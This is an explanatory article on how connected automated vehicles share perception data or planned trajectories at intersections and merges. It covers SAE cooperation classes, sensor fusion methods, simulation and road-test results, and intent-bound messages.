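# How Automated Vehicles Cooperate at Intersections and Merges: Sharing Planned Trajectories or Sharing Perception

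## What vehicles cannot know at a merge or crossing

Connected automated vehicles (CAVs) drive themselves and exchange radio messages with other vehicles or roadside equipment. This exchange is called vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication. Much of the research on it concerns intersections, roundabouts and motorway on-ramps, where paths cross or join and one vehicle's safe move depends on what the others do next. Researchers broadly agree that messages could help there, but disagree about what the messages should contain.

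Suppose a car is waiting at the end of a side road to turn right onto a main road, in a country that drives on the right. A delivery truck at the kerb blocks most of its view to the left, where another car is approaching at 50 km/h. The waiting car is the ego vehicle, the usual term for the vehicle whose decision is under discussion. It needs six seconds of free road to pull out without making anyone brake, which is a little over 80 metres at the other car's speed. If the ego vehicle can see only 40 metres of road to the left, a car just beyond that distance would arrive in under three seconds. Seeing no car is therefore poor evidence that the road is clear, and the ego vehicle has to wait or creep forward until its sensors can see past the truck.

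Once the truck drives off, the ego vehicle can see the approaching car, which is 60 metres away and a little over four seconds from the junction, and can measure its position and speed well. It still cannot tell whether the car will carry straight on, turn into the side road, or slow down to let the ego vehicle in. If the car turns off, the ego vehicle can leave at once. If the car carries straight on, pulling out would force it to brake hard. A sharper camera would not resolve this, because the answer depends on the car's route and driving style, which no sensor measures.

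The ego vehicle thus does not know what objects are hidden from it or how the objects it can see will move. The European standards body ETSI addresses the second problem in *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS)* (2024), a preparatory study for a standard. Road users' next moves depend on their chosen routes, the physical limits of their vehicles and their comfort preferences, none of which others can observe. Because of this uncertainty, road users drive more slowly and wait for larger gaps, which makes traffic less efficient.

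### Perceiving, predicting and planning

Automated driving software commonly works by continuously repeating three steps. In the perception step, it turns the output of cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects. *Managed Automated Driving (MAD)* (Mizdrak, Lucente and colleagues, 2026) describes a roadside installation in the German city of Braunschweig that performs this step. One of its sensor poles detects and classifies pedestrians, bicycles and cars from camera and lidar data, then tracks each one with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that corrects its estimate of an object's state with every new measurement. The resulting list gives each object's position, orientation, speed and type, with a confidence score.

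Next, the software predicts where every object on the list will be over the following seconds. The methods can be simple. The Braunschweig software assumes that a pedestrian will keep the same speed and heading. For cars, it uses the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for how drivers adjust their speed to the vehicle ahead. In the planning step, the software chooses a path and a speed that keep clear of the predicted positions.

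The two kinds of missing information cause errors at different points in this sequence. A car behind the truck never enters the object list, so later steps cannot react to it unless the planner is designed to assume that every blind spot might contain a car. A visible car with an unknown route is on the list, but its predicted path may be wrong. If it is, the planner either pulls out in front of the car or waits through a gap it could have used safely.

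Messages can enter at each step.

- At the perception step, a vehicle can add to its list any sender that broadcasts its own position, speed and heading. Radio works where cameras and radar have no line of sight, so a car with a transmitter shows up even behind a truck.
- Also at the perception step, another vehicle or a roadside unit (a fixed radio at the road, often with its own sensors) can report what it detects, including road users that have no radio. The receiver has to merge these reports with its own list, so that one car does not become two.
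- At the prediction step, a vehicle's broadcast of its planned trajectory, in whatever form the sender encodes it, can replace the receiver's guess.
- At the planning step, one vehicle can ask another to change its plan, and the two can settle on a joint one.
- A roadside computer can also supply the finished plan. The automated cars in Braunschweig gave the roadside trajectory priority over their own while they were inside the managed area and the trajectory passed their safety checks, and they kept a plan of their own as a backup.

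ETSI judges that reports of position and shared detections give the ego vehicle more information and improve its predictions, but that even with them it can never establish other road users' exact plans with much certainty. Sharing planned trajectories has a different limit. A broadcast trajectory reveals its sender even when the sender is hidden from view, but it doesn't reveal road users that don't transmit, such as a cyclist without a transmitter behind a truck.

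### Four classes of cooperation

The standard vocabulary for these exchanges comes from SAE International, the engineering society that also defined the widely used levels of driving automation. SAE first published its document J3216 in 2020, and the current edition is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025). It covers communication between machines that supports a vehicle driving itself, though SAE says it does not mean to suggest that automated driving needs such cooperation to be safe. J3216 defines four classes, A to D, by degree of cooperation. A glossary from FAME, a European project, reproduces the 2021 edition's definitions.

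Class A is status sharing, in which the sender gives information about itself and the traffic around it. FAME's *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025) summarizes this as "Here I am, and here is what I see." Class A therefore includes perception sharing, and one of the glossary's examples is a roadside device at a crosswalk that reports an approaching pedestrian to nearby vehicles. Status sharing in the narrow sense means broadcasting one's own position, speed and heading, which at a junction makes only the sender visible. Perception sharing means sending sensor data, learned features or detected objects, so that others can perceive road users they cannot see themselves.

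In Class B, intent sharing, the sender also shares its own planned actions. Receivers need not act on the information, and FAME's *Intent-sharing cooperation* (2025) states that every road user must drive competently whatever the others do. Announcing a lane change doesn't give an automated car a right to the lane. A car behind it may slow down to make room, as in the glossary's example, but is not committed to doing so.

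In Class C, agreement-seeking cooperation, particular vehicles or devices exchange a sequence of messages aimed at a common plan ("Let's do this together"). According to FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025), it differs from Class B in that a participant may propose plans for others as well as announce its own. The distinction is less clear in practice. *Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers* (Häfner, Ott and Schmitt, 2023) describes protocols in which vehicles never reply to one another. Instead, a car broadcasts its plan, and others infer its consent when the plan changes to make room for them. The paper places such a protocol in Class B if vehicles share only their plans, and in Class C if a vehicle also broadcasts a trajectory that it would prefer and expects others to accommodate.

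Class D is prescriptive cooperation, in which one party follows another's directions ("I will do as directed"). The receiving vehicle need not be willing, because there is a prior understanding that it will obey certain commands in certain circumstances. FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025) names road authorities and fleet operations centres as parties that might give these commands. Pedestrians and conventional cars can take part in Classes A and B but not in Class D, since their radio equipment does not control how they move. ETSI uses the term more narrowly, for critical situations such as clearing a corridor for an ambulance or recovering a stolen driverless car, and requires special permission from an authority. Its version is also less binding, since the receiving vehicles check and accept the message before anyone acts. ETSI adds that traffic lights and speed limits already work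 as prescriptive messages.

Standards bodies have built families of messages around these functions. The table gives the principal ones.

| Function | Content | European message | US message | Step it feeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | The sender's own position, speed and heading | Cooperative awareness message (CAM) | Basic safety message (BSM) | Perception |
| Detections | Objects that the sender's sensors have found | Collective perception message (CPM) | Sensor data sharing message (SDSM) | Perception |
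| Plans and requests | Planned or desired manoeuvres, offers and replies | Manoeuvre coordination message (MCM) | Messages under SAE J3186 | Prediction and planning |

Europe has treated the three rows as successive stages. *A Survey on Decentralized Cooperative Maneuver Coordination for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Maksimovski, Festag and Facchi, 2021) calls the status messages "Day 1" and shared detections "Day 2", and describes manoeuvre coordination as a third phase. Deployment has followed roughly that order. Most roadside systems in service are still limited to Classes A and B, according to Mizdrak and colleagues, while researchers have tested the higher classes mainly in simulation.

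### Conflict zones, right of way and deadlock

The conflict zone is the stretch of road that two vehicles' paths share and that only one vehicle may occupy at a time. At a crossing, it is the area where the two paths intersect. At a merge, it begins where the lanes join, and the second vehicle must wait its turn and also keep a following distance.

Right of way legally determines which of two vehicles must yield at the conflict zone. Traffic lights, stop signs and yield signs assign it, and junctions without them follow a general rule, such as priority for the vehicle coming from the right. A vehicle that has to yield looks for a gap, the interval between one vehicle on the priority road leaving the conflict zone and the next one reaching it. In the scene with the truck, the ego vehicle needs a six-second gap. It can wait for one, or a driver on the main road can choose to open one. Sharing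 plans can help with the second possibility. In the protocols that Maksimovski and colleagues review, a vehicle can broadcast the trajectory it is going to drive along with one it would prefer but cannot drive because another vehicle has right of way.

Priority rules can also fail to produce an order. Where the car from the right goes first, four cars that reach an unsigned crossing from different directions at the same moment must all wait, because each has another on its right. This is called deadlock. Even two automated vehicles can deadlock if each predicts that the other will go and plans to yield. Sharing perception does not help the four cars, which can already see one another. Broadcasting plans may not help either, if all four plan to wait. One vehicle has to propose an order that the others accept, or a rule known to all has to break the tie.

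### How many people crashes at intersections kill

About a quarter of US road deaths and half of US traffic injuries each year occur in connection with intersections, according to the Federal Highway Administration's (FHWA) web page *About Intersection Safety*. In 2022, the latest year listed, 12,036 of the country's 42,514 road deaths involved an intersection, up from 10,148 in 2018. Total US road deaths have since fallen, to 39,254 in 2024, according to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). Traffic signals were present in 4,204 of the 2022 intersection deaths, so almost two-thirds occurred at intersections without them. FHWA's count includes driveways but has no category for motorway on-ramps, so it provides little information about merging at speed. These statistics also do not measure how many deaths and injuries V2X could prevent.

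The European share is smaller. Junctions accounted for 18% of road deaths in the 27 countries of the European Union, and junction deaths were 10% lower than in 2019, according to a European Commission report. The National Technical University of Athens, which contributed to the work, summarises that report in *European Commission Junctions Facts and Figures Report* (2024). The American and European shares are not strictly comparable, since the American one includes driveways. Mizdrak and colleagues cite earlier work that puts 43% of all reported crashes in the EU at intersections, but about 21% of injuries and deaths.

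Vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, were involved in 63% of the EU's junction deaths. ETSI considers their movements the hardest to forecast because they have little inertia and the road layout constrains them less than it does cars. In the United States, 1,272 of the 2022 deaths at signals involved someone running a red light. A driver who is about to run a red light by mistake has no plan to do so that the car could broadcast, but a roadside sensor could still detect the car. Neither statistic separates crashes in which a driver did not see the other party from crashes in which a driver saw the other party but misjudged what it would do.

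### Four views of what to exchange

Researchers who put perception sharing first argue that vehicles should send one another what their sensors detect, because many road users carry no radio and a planner cannot avoid an object missing from its list. Advocates of broadcasting planned trajectories argue that uncertainty about what visible vehicles will do in the next few seconds does more harm, and that only those vehicles can remove it. Others argue that vehicles should negotiate, because when two plans depend on each other, neither is settled until both vehicles accept a joint manoeuvre. Proponents of a coordinator would let a roadside or edge computer (a machine on the network close to the road) decide the order, since it can watch the whole junction and assign crossing times or trajectories to every vehicle it controls.

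Engineers often combine these approaches. The Braunschweig installation broadcasts detected objects and sends trajectories to the cars it manages. SAE's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) describes a merge in which roadside equipment directs the vehicles while they exchange status or agreement-seeking messages with each other.

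## The case for sharing perception

A vehicle can share what its sensors detect without committing to a particular manoeuvre. After reporting a cyclist at the kerb, it can still brake, turn or change lanes. The vehicle that receives the report still plans its own movements and remains responsible for them. This is a practical advantage over sharing plans, negotiating agreements or using a coordinator, because manufacturers have to trust other companies' detections but not their driving.

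Perception sharing also covers road users who have no transmitter and so cannot broadcast a plan. One car with a clear view can add a pedestrian, a cyclist and an older car to the object list of every connected automated vehicle within radio range. According to *Situation-aware Autonomous Driving Decision Making with Cooperative Perception on Demand* (2024), sharing only sensor information therefore suits the mix of road users in city traffic better than central control or shared intentions.

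*An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much sharing perception could reduce the danger from hidden road users. The study used recorded trajectories from intersections in four Chinese cities and from four kinds of road in Waymo's open dataset, and identified when vehicles or the roadside blocked one road user's view of another. It gave each hidden moment a weight that rises with the pair's relative speed and falls with the square of the distance between them, then added up the weights for as long as the view stayed blocked. When every vehicle shared its perception, the risk in the worst tenth of cases fell to about 1% of its original level or less in ten of the twelve settings, including all four that paired vehicles with vulnerable road users. On the merging lane, a quarter of the risk remained because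 no vehicle could see some of the others. These figures are an upper limit on the benefit, since the calculation assumes instant radio messages and all-round sensors on every vehicle. The gain is much smaller when only some vehicles share.

### Raw data, learned features and object lists

A sender can share its perception at three stages of processing. Researchers name these variants by when the receiver combines, or fuses, the data with its own. The sender shares raw measurements in early fusion, the partly processed output of a neural network in intermediate fusion, and finished object lists in late fusion.

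All forms of shared perception depend on the sender's pose, meaning its position and heading at the moment of measurement. Sensors measure relative to the car that carries them, so the receiver has to rotate and shift every position into a common frame. A point p in the sender's frame lies at R(θ)p + t, where t is the sender's position, θ its heading and R(θ) the matrix that rotates by that angle. A heading error of 0.6° shifts the reported position of an object 50 m from the sender sideways by half a metre. Delay also causes errors. A car at 50 km/h covers 2.8 m in 200 milliseconds, so a report that old places it well behind its true position.

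In early fusion, the sender transmits raw measurements, usually its lidar point cloud. The receiver converts these points to its own coordinate frame, adds them to its own cloud and runs one detector on the result. The detector can then recognise an object that each vehicle sees only in part, such as a cyclist whose front wheel is visible to one car and back wheel to the other. *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* (2025), a survey, describes early fusion as the variant that preserves the most information, but notes that it needs precise calibration and synchronised clocks.

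Sharing raw lidar data requires a fast radio link. *COOPERNAUT* (Cui, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) puts the required rate at 60 megabits per second (Mbps) without compression, which corresponds to one lidar sending 65,536 points ten times a second, with three 32-bit coordinates per point. In the paper's tests with real vehicle radios on moving cars, DSRC, the older of the two main radio technologies for cars, carried 2.0 Mbps, and the cellular-based C-V2X carried 7.2 Mbps.

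In intermediate fusion, the sender runs the first layers of the detection network, which turn its sensor data into a grid of the road as seen from above. Each cell holds a list of numbers, called features, that encode what the sensors found there. The sender transmits this grid, and the receiver aligns it with its own. *Spatiotemporal Feature Alignment and Weighted Fusion in Collaborative Perception* (2026) describes this alignment in two steps: the receiver first projects the grid into its own frame and then adjusts the features for movement since the measurement. The receiver then combines the two grids cell by cell, for example by keeping the larger value or computing a weighted average, and the remaining layers produce the detections. Adjusting for movement only works if the projection was accurate. In *CoAnchor* (2026), a 200-millisecond delay combined with pose errors of 0.6 m and 0.6°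 left false duplicates of moving objects in the scene even after the time correction.

*SimBEV2X* (2026) rates intermediate fusion as more accurate than the alternatives but notes that accuracy drops sharply unless all participants use identical feature-extracting networks. To deploy it, rival carmakers would have to agree on one network and update it together.

Features are not necessarily smaller than raw data. *HEAD* (Qu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a calculated 660 Mbps for four well-known methods that send complete feature grids with 256 numbers per cell. That is eleven times the figure for raw lidar in the COOPERNAUT study, though the sensors differed. *SRA-CP* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives about 300 Mbps for features of up to 2 megabytes per frame. Much of the research on intermediate fusion is therefore about sending fewer numbers per cell, or only the cells that matter.

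In late fusion, each vehicle detects objects on its own and sends a list of boxes with position, size, heading, speed and type. The European and American standard messages for shared detections use this approach. The receiver converts each box to its own coordinate frame, can move it forward along its heading to compensate for the message's age, and matches it against its own list. Where two boxes overlap, the receiver deletes one or averages them. Any sensor and any detector can produce such a list, so *SimBEV2X* treats late fusion as the variant that suits mixed fleets.

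But object lists lose information. If two cars each see half of a cyclist and neither recognises it, neither reports it. *SparseCoop* (2025) stresses that the combined result is limited by the quality of each car's own detector and of the conversion between the cars' coordinate frames. *VeriFuse* (2026) points out that when one car reports an object that another should be able to see but does not, fixed geometric rules cannot determine whether the report is a false alarm or the second car missed a real object.

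The HEAD study compared the options on V2V4Real, a dataset that two cars recorded in real traffic. It measured average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms, and counted a box as correct if it overlapped the true one by at least half. Object lists scored 40.4 out of 100 and needed 0.09 Mbps. The four feature-sharing methods scored between 43.0 and 51.0 at 660 Mbps, so the best of them scored about ten points higher than object lists but sent about seven thousand times as much data. HEAD itself, which sends only the much smaller maps from the detector's final layers, scored 48.4 at 41.6 Mbps. In a simulated test on a map of Culver City, where the two cars ran different detectors, object lists scored 75.6, lower than the 77.7 for a car that received nothing.

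Average precision counts every object equally, whether it is a parked car far behind or a van about to cross the ego vehicle's path. Liu, Ma and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that only about 0.1% of driving scenarios require shared perception. Crashes are rare too, so this is not an argument against sharing, but it does make average precision weak evidence of whether a car will drive more safely.

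### What an earlier warning is worth

Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a crossing at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s. A building hides the side street, where another car is coming and has right of way. The ego vehicle needs 0.5 s to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s², which is a hard stop. Its stopping distance is the distance it covers before the brakes act plus the braking distance:

d = vt + v²/2a = 13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9²/(2 × 6) ≈ 7 + 16 = 23 m

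If the ego vehicle is 20 m from the conflict zone when its own sensors first detect the crossing car, it cannot stop in time. It travels 7 m before the brakes act, and braking hard over the remaining 13 m only slows it to about 6 m/s (22 km/h) by the time it enters the zone.

Now suppose that a car waiting on the far side can see into the side street and reports the crossing car while the ego vehicle is still 60 m away. After the response time, 53 m remain, and the ego vehicle can stop by braking at 1.8 m/s². If arriving one second later is enough to let the other car through, the ego vehicle can brake at 1.2 m/s² and never slow below about 8 m/s. It travels another 1.4 m for every 100 milliseconds of message delay, which matters little at 60 m.

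The ego vehicle could also avoid the crash without any message by approaching more slowly. From 46 km/h it could barely stop within 20 m, and with only 10 m of warning it would have to approach at 30 km/h. A shared detection therefore prevents a crash only if the receiver would otherwise have driven too fast for what it could see. A cautious vehicle would have slowed down, so the detection saves it time instead.

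The simulations in *AutoCast* (2021) show both effects. In one, a car has to overtake while an obstruction hides the oncoming traffic. Without shared perception, the car passed safely in 20% of the test configurations, crashed in about 5%, and had a near miss in about 20%; the rest ended in deadlock. With sharing, it passed without crashing in every configuration, but had near misses in about 5%. The average time available to react at 20 km/h rose from 0.31 s to 13.3 s.

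### CooperDrive: object lists on real cars

*CooperDrive* (Qu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested object sharing on real vehicles. The Toyota InfoTech Labs team equipped two Toyota Sienna minivans with lidar, satellite positioning and prototype vehicle-to-vehicle radios. Each van runs its own detector and sends the other its position and orientation, along with a list of the objects it has detected and their speeds. The planner is the same with and without sharing, so any difference in the planned path comes from the additional objects.

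The team put much of its effort into localisation because an error in the sender's pose shifts everything the sender reports. The detector's neural network also picks out fixed edges, such as road boundaries and walls, and the software matches these to a stored map. The researchers tested this on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, by adding artificial errors to the starting position. Matching reduced the average position error from 2.26 m to 0.52 m and the heading error from 4.5° to 0.7°. Errors of that size would still shift the reported position of a car 50 m from the sender by roughly a metre. From the worst starting positions, which were 5.61 m off on average, an error of 2.12 m remained, more than half the width of a typical traffic lane.

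The receiving van converts both object lists to the same world coordinates and merges them. It gives more weight to its own measurement when the object is within its field of view, and less to remote measurements that are old, uncertain or from a less trusted source. The planner then predicts where each object will be and caps the van's speed at √(2as), where a is the maximum deceleration and s is the distance to the nearest predicted conflict or stop line. An extra object can never lengthen s, so in this design shared detections can lower the speed cap but not raise it.

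That property keeps a vehicle from driving faster because of another vehicle's report, but it also limits what sharing can achieve. If an object list shows no car in the side street, the sender may have seen that the street was empty, or it may not have been able to see into it. CooperDrive therefore cannot use the other van's view to conclude that a blind spot is clear. By contrast, vehicles in Liu and colleagues' SRA-CP broadcast which areas they can see.

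The road tests took place in what the paper describes as a complex urban environment, with and without a clear line of sight. Latency measurements covered five scenarios: left and right turns at an intersection, left and right turns at a T-junction, and a crossing with poor visibility. The full sequence of perception, localisation, communication and planning took 89 milliseconds on average. The paper gives a data rate of 90 kilobits per second, the same figure that HEAD reports for object lists on V2V4Real.

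In the left-turn example, a car approaches from the left behind an obstruction. Using only its own sensors, the ego van does not detect the car until the ninth of ten time steps, when the car is already entering the area where they could collide. When the vans share detections, the other van reports the car from the start, and the ego van plans to stop before that area. During a right turn at a T-junction, the van stopped late and abruptly without shared detections but planned a smooth, early stop with them.

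Averaged over all scenarios, the shortest predicted time to a collision rose from 2.05 to 6.62 s, and the van's closest distance to a conflict zone grew from 2.01 to 4.12 m. The deceleration needed to avoid a crash fell from 0.312 to 0.060 m/s². The share of planning steps that violated a safety constraint fell from 18% to 2%. Most violations involved entering a conflict zone or coming too close to another vehicle.

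These numbers support the argument from stopping distance, since the same planner left wider margins when it learned of hidden cars sooner, but they don't measure crashes. Even without sharing, the average deceleration needed was well below the 1.8 m/s² of the easy stop in the worked example. The paper reports only averages, without the number of runs or the spread between them, and the sending van was always in a position to see what the ego van could not. Other real-vehicle work is at an earlier stage. In *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026), two cars on a test track exchanged standard detection messages while a third broadcast only its position, but the perception scores came from a simulated copy of the scene.

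### From detection scores to driving scores

Without crashing real cars, researchers can use simulators to measure how often sharing perception prevents collisions. For years, however, most studies of cooperative perception used recordings and scored how well the software detected objects. The events in a recording stay the same whatever the software decides. In a closed-loop test, the software's decisions affect what happens next, so braking late leads to a crash and braking early may hold up traffic.

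COOPERNAUT was an early closed-loop test of shared perception. Cui and colleagues built AutoCastSim, an extension of the CARLA driving simulator, with three scenarios from the US road safety agency's pre-crash catalogue. The ego car overtakes a truck that hides oncoming traffic, turns left while a truck blocks its view of the opposite lanes, or crosses an intersection while a queue of vehicles hides another car running a red light. The car on a collision course has no radio, so while it is hidden, the ego car can detect it only through other vehicles' sensors.

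Each sender reduces its lidar scan to 128 points with 128 features each, a form of intermediate fusion. The ego car combines its own data with messages from up to three neighbours, and a neural network turns the result directly into steering, throttle and braking. The network learned by imitating an expert program with access to all the information in the simulation. Each model drove 27 accident-prone configurations three times. Success rate is the share of trials in which the car reaches its goal in time without a collision or a prolonged standstill.

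| What the cars share | Overtaking: success / collision | Left turn: success / collision | Red-light violation: success / collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.3% / 35.8% | 40.3% / 55.6% | 47.3% / 51.4% |
| Raw lidar points | 81.9% / 11.9% | 72.8% / 26.3% | 78.6% / 17.7% |
| COOPERNAUT features | 90.5% / 4.5% | 80.7% / 18.1% | 80.7% / 17.7% |

On average, sharing features raised the success rate by about 40 percentage points. It also worked better than sharing the raw data the features came from. Cui and colleagues suspect this is because features are less sensitive to position errors. Another possible reason is that graphics card memory limited the raw-data model to 4,096 combined points.

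Sending the features takes 5.1 Mbps, less than the 7.2 Mbps the team measured for C-V2X. That rate is for one sender, however, and three senders on the same channel would exceed the limit. The test also left out transmission delay and assumed accurate positions. The expert drove at only 20 km/h, and none of the hidden hazards were pedestrians. The team warned that its method of thinning lidar points might not suit small objects.

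*Towards Collaborative Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents a broader test called V2Xverse, also built on CARLA. It has 24 types of scenario and 67 routes, which average 412 m. Traffic lights are off, some pedestrians ignore the rules, and people or vehicles emerge from behind buildings and parked cars. The main measure is the driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor. This factor starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies it by 0.50, hitting a vehicle by 0.60 and hitting a fixed object by 0.65. A car that finishes its route but hits one pedestrian scores 50.

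The same paper introduced CoDriving, a system that chooses which features to send according to where the receiver intends to drive. It works as follows:

1. The ego car plans a path from its own sensor data.
2. It turns this path into a request map, in which each grid cell scores exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance to the nearest point on the path and σ sets how quickly the score falls off.
3. The sender multiplies each score by its own confidence that the cell contains an object.
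4. It sends features only for the cells with the highest products, as many as the data limit allows.
5. The ego car fuses these with its own features, detects objects again and plans a new path.

The request map roughly shows the ego car's planned path. CoDriving uses it only to select features, but a sender could also use it to infer that path, so the system already shares a rough form of intent.

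Liu and colleagues put several earlier perception methods into the same driving system and retrained the planning network for each. The main results with lidar were:

| What the ego car receives | Driving score | Pedestrian collisions per km | Vehicle collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.8 | 2.99 | 1.71 |
| Object lists | 52.4 | 2.07 | 1.30 |
| Raw data | 59.1 | 1.41 | 2.35 |
| Full feature grid (V2X-ViT) | 39.4 | 2.61 | 4.05 |
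| Selected features (CoDriving) | 77.2 | 0.73 | 0.47 |

An expert program with perfect information scored 82.6. The paper's headline improvement of 62% is over TCP, the best single-vehicle system from other researchers, which scored 47.5. CoDriving scored more than twice as high as its own version without sharing. With cameras instead of lidar, the gain from sharing was much smaller, from 38.9 to 45.1.

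The table also shows that detection scores are a poor guide to driving. V2X-ViT detected vehicles more accurately than late fusion (0.91 against 0.86 in average precision at half overlap), yet the car using it drove faster and hit vehicles three times as often. Sharing object lists, which needs the least bandwidth, raised the driving score by almost 19 points. COOPERNAUT scored only 8.4 on V2Xverse and completed 12% of the average route, which Liu and colleagues attribute to overfitting, meaning the network learned its training situations too narrowly.

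V2Xverse's setup favors perception sharing because it moves a simulated roadside unit with lidar and cameras to 12 m ahead of the ego car every five seconds. Real roadside units are fixed, and a passing car does not always have a useful view. CoDriving kept its advantage under worse conditions than the standard test. It beat the version without sharing by 47% with pose errors of 0.6 m and 0.6°, and it still did better than that version with messages 600 milliseconds old, when the other sharing methods had lost their advantage.

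### Position and speed without a plan

A detection records a car's position and speed, but not where its driver is going. If the ego vehicle can already see the car, another vehicle's report would only repeat what the ego vehicle's own sensors measure. The lists that CooperDrive exchanges do not even include whether a car's indicator is flashing, which a camera might have picked up.

Supporters of perception sharing can reply that prediction fills much of this gap. For a long time, most road users will have no way to send a plan, so every automated vehicle needs good prediction software anyway. Shared detections let this software start earlier and give it a longer track of a car's movement to work with. CooperDrive's planner, for example, predicts the future position of a car that the ego van cannot yet see.

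Wang, Karlsson and colleagues (2026), in *ITS Fairy*, tested how well a very simple prediction works. A server collects the status and detection messages of all vehicles in an area and works out which objects are missing from each vehicle's own reports. It sends the vehicle data only on missing objects that would come within 5 m of it if both kept their current speed and direction. The message gives the object's position, heading and speed, with no warning or instruction. The receiving vehicle runs the same calculation and decides what to do.

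In simulations of a lane merge and a four-way crossing, buildings hid the vehicles from one another. For each encounter, the team recorded the lowest value of the time remaining until the two vehicles' closest approach. At the merge, at speeds from 40 to 120 km/h, the median was at most 0.08 s without assistance and between 3.8 and 9.5 s with it. Assisted vehicles also cleared the merge faster, by about 11% at 30 km/h and almost half at 120 km/h, because they adjusted their speed gradually instead of braking to a halt. The team cautions that the time measure overstates the contrast. A vehicle can compute it only once it knows about both vehicles, so late detection alone pushes the value towards zero, even if the vehicles would not have crashed.

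The simulated vehicles were also easy to predict. Those at the crossing all drove straight, and every vehicle followed a fixed priority rule with a tie-break that always settled the order. The experiment shows that knowing early about a hidden car is valuable when a simple forecast correctly predicts what the car will do, but it did not test drivers who turn off or slow down to let someone in.

Forecast errors matter more the further ahead the ego vehicle has to look. If the other driver starts braking at 2 m/s² and the forecast assumes constant speed, the forecast is wrong by ½ × 2 × t² metres after t seconds. After one second the error is 1 m, and new detections arriving several times a second can correct it before it affects an emergency stop. After six seconds, the time the ego vehicle needs to pull out of the side road, the error is 36 m. New detections show the braking only once it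 has begun, and by then the ego vehicle may have missed a usable gap.

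## The case for broadcasting planned trajectories

If the car approaching the side road drives itself, its planner has already computed the next move that the ego vehicle needs to predict. The planner sets a path and speed for the next several seconds and keeps revising them, using the car's route, comfort settings and sensor data. If the car is about to slow for a pedestrian hidden from the ego vehicle, its plan includes the braking before its speed changes.

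Advocates of intent sharing conclude that a car's own plan shows what it will do in the next few seconds better than anyone else's prediction. Wang, Avedisov and colleagues (2024) add in *Intent Sharing in Cooperative Maneuvering* that estimating another driver's intent from position and speed can be inaccurate and take too long to compute.

A broadcast also needs no reply, and one message serves every receiver in range, including vehicles the sender has not noticed. This matters in mixed traffic, where Wang and colleagues expect negotiation to be infeasible in many encounters for decades. The drawback is that receivers cannot influence the sender's plan. Mahajan and Zhang (2023), in *Intent-Aware Autonomous Driving*, read SAE's definition as meaning that the sender carries out its plan however the receiver responds.

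### Planned trajectories and bounds on motion

The most direct way to encode a plan is as a trajectory, either a series of timed future positions or a curve that gives position as a function of time. Gupta, Ard and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Degradation Attacks in Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Intention Sharing*, use trajectories for car following. The leading car sends the positions, speeds and accelerations that its controller has planned for each step of the coming seconds. The follower uses these values instead of its own extrapolation, which assumes that the leader's current acceleration will continue. In their tests, the follower was a real car with computer-controlled steering and pedals, and the leader existed only in a traffic simulator.

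A trajectory describes a single future, and the sender may replace it as soon as traffic changes. The receiver cannot tell from the trajectory's points alone whether the sender might arrive a second earlier than planned, so a receiver that wants a safety margin has to guess its size.

Wang and colleagues instead encode intent as bounds. Their message for movement along a lane contains the lane number, the minimum and maximum speed and acceleration, and the horizon (the period for which these limits hold). In one of their examples, a car on a motorway broadcasts that for the next 8 seconds it will stay in the leftmost lane, drive at between 29 and 32 m/s, and keep its acceleration between −0.7 and 0.9 m/s². These limits are narrower than the car's physical capabilities. The receiver can use them and the car's current position to calculate every place the car might be at each moment.

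The messages in the team's experiments were 51 bytes each, so sending one every second uses about 0.4 kilobits per second. The object lists in CooperDrive needed 90 kilobits per second.

Bounds also work for human-driven cars, which have no stored trajectory to transmit. Such a car can record how its driver usually behaves at a similar place and send the range of speeds and accelerations it has observed. The range becomes much narrower if the driver switches on cruise control. In one test message, a car travelling at 13.38 m/s announced that it would stay within about 0.5 m/s of that speed. An automated car can take its bounds from its planner, so the same message works for both, and the receiver can judge from the width of the range how uncertain the sender's future motion is. Software can keep an automated car within the limits it has announced, but a human driver has not agreed to any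 limits and may not know what the car has sent.

Mahajan and Zhang use a coarser code for a simulated motorway merge. Their sender can keep going, change lane to the left or right, speed up or slow down, and its message lists which of these five actions it may take. The merging car learned by trial and error, and merged more reliably and efficiently when it received the list. However, the sender always kept to its list and never changed it during a run.

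### When merging ahead is certain to be safe

To use such a message, the ego vehicle has to turn it into a decision. Wang, Avedisov and colleagues (2023), in *Conflict Analysis for Cooperative Maneuvering With Status and Intent Sharing*, developed a method for automated vehicles, and the 2024 paper extends it to human drivers. Merging ahead succeeds if the ego vehicle's rear has left the zone by the time the other car's front reaches it. The analysis sorts every combination of the two cars' positions and speeds into one of three sets:

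- In the no-conflict set, the ego vehicle can merge ahead safely whatever the other car does.
- In the uncertain set, success depends on what the other car does.
- In the conflict set, the ego vehicle cannot merge ahead safely whatever the other car does.

"Whatever the other car does" covers every motion within that car's limits. Without an intent message, those limits are the car's physical limits and the highest speed the ego vehicle considers plausible. An intent message narrows these limits, so the other car has fewer possible motions from the same position, and some situations move out of the uncertain set.

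Human and automated ego vehicles need different definitions. Let P stand for a successful merge ahead, u₀ for the ego vehicle's acceleration over time and u₁ for the other car's. The no-conflict sets are then:

Automated ego vehicle: for all u₁ there exists a u₀ such that P

Human-driven ego vehicle: for all u₁ and for all u₀, P

An automated vehicle can merge without conflict if at least one way of driving works, because its software can choose that one. An assistant that advises a human driver cannot control the pedals, so the merge has to work for every way that driver normally merges. The no-conflict set is therefore smaller for a human driver.

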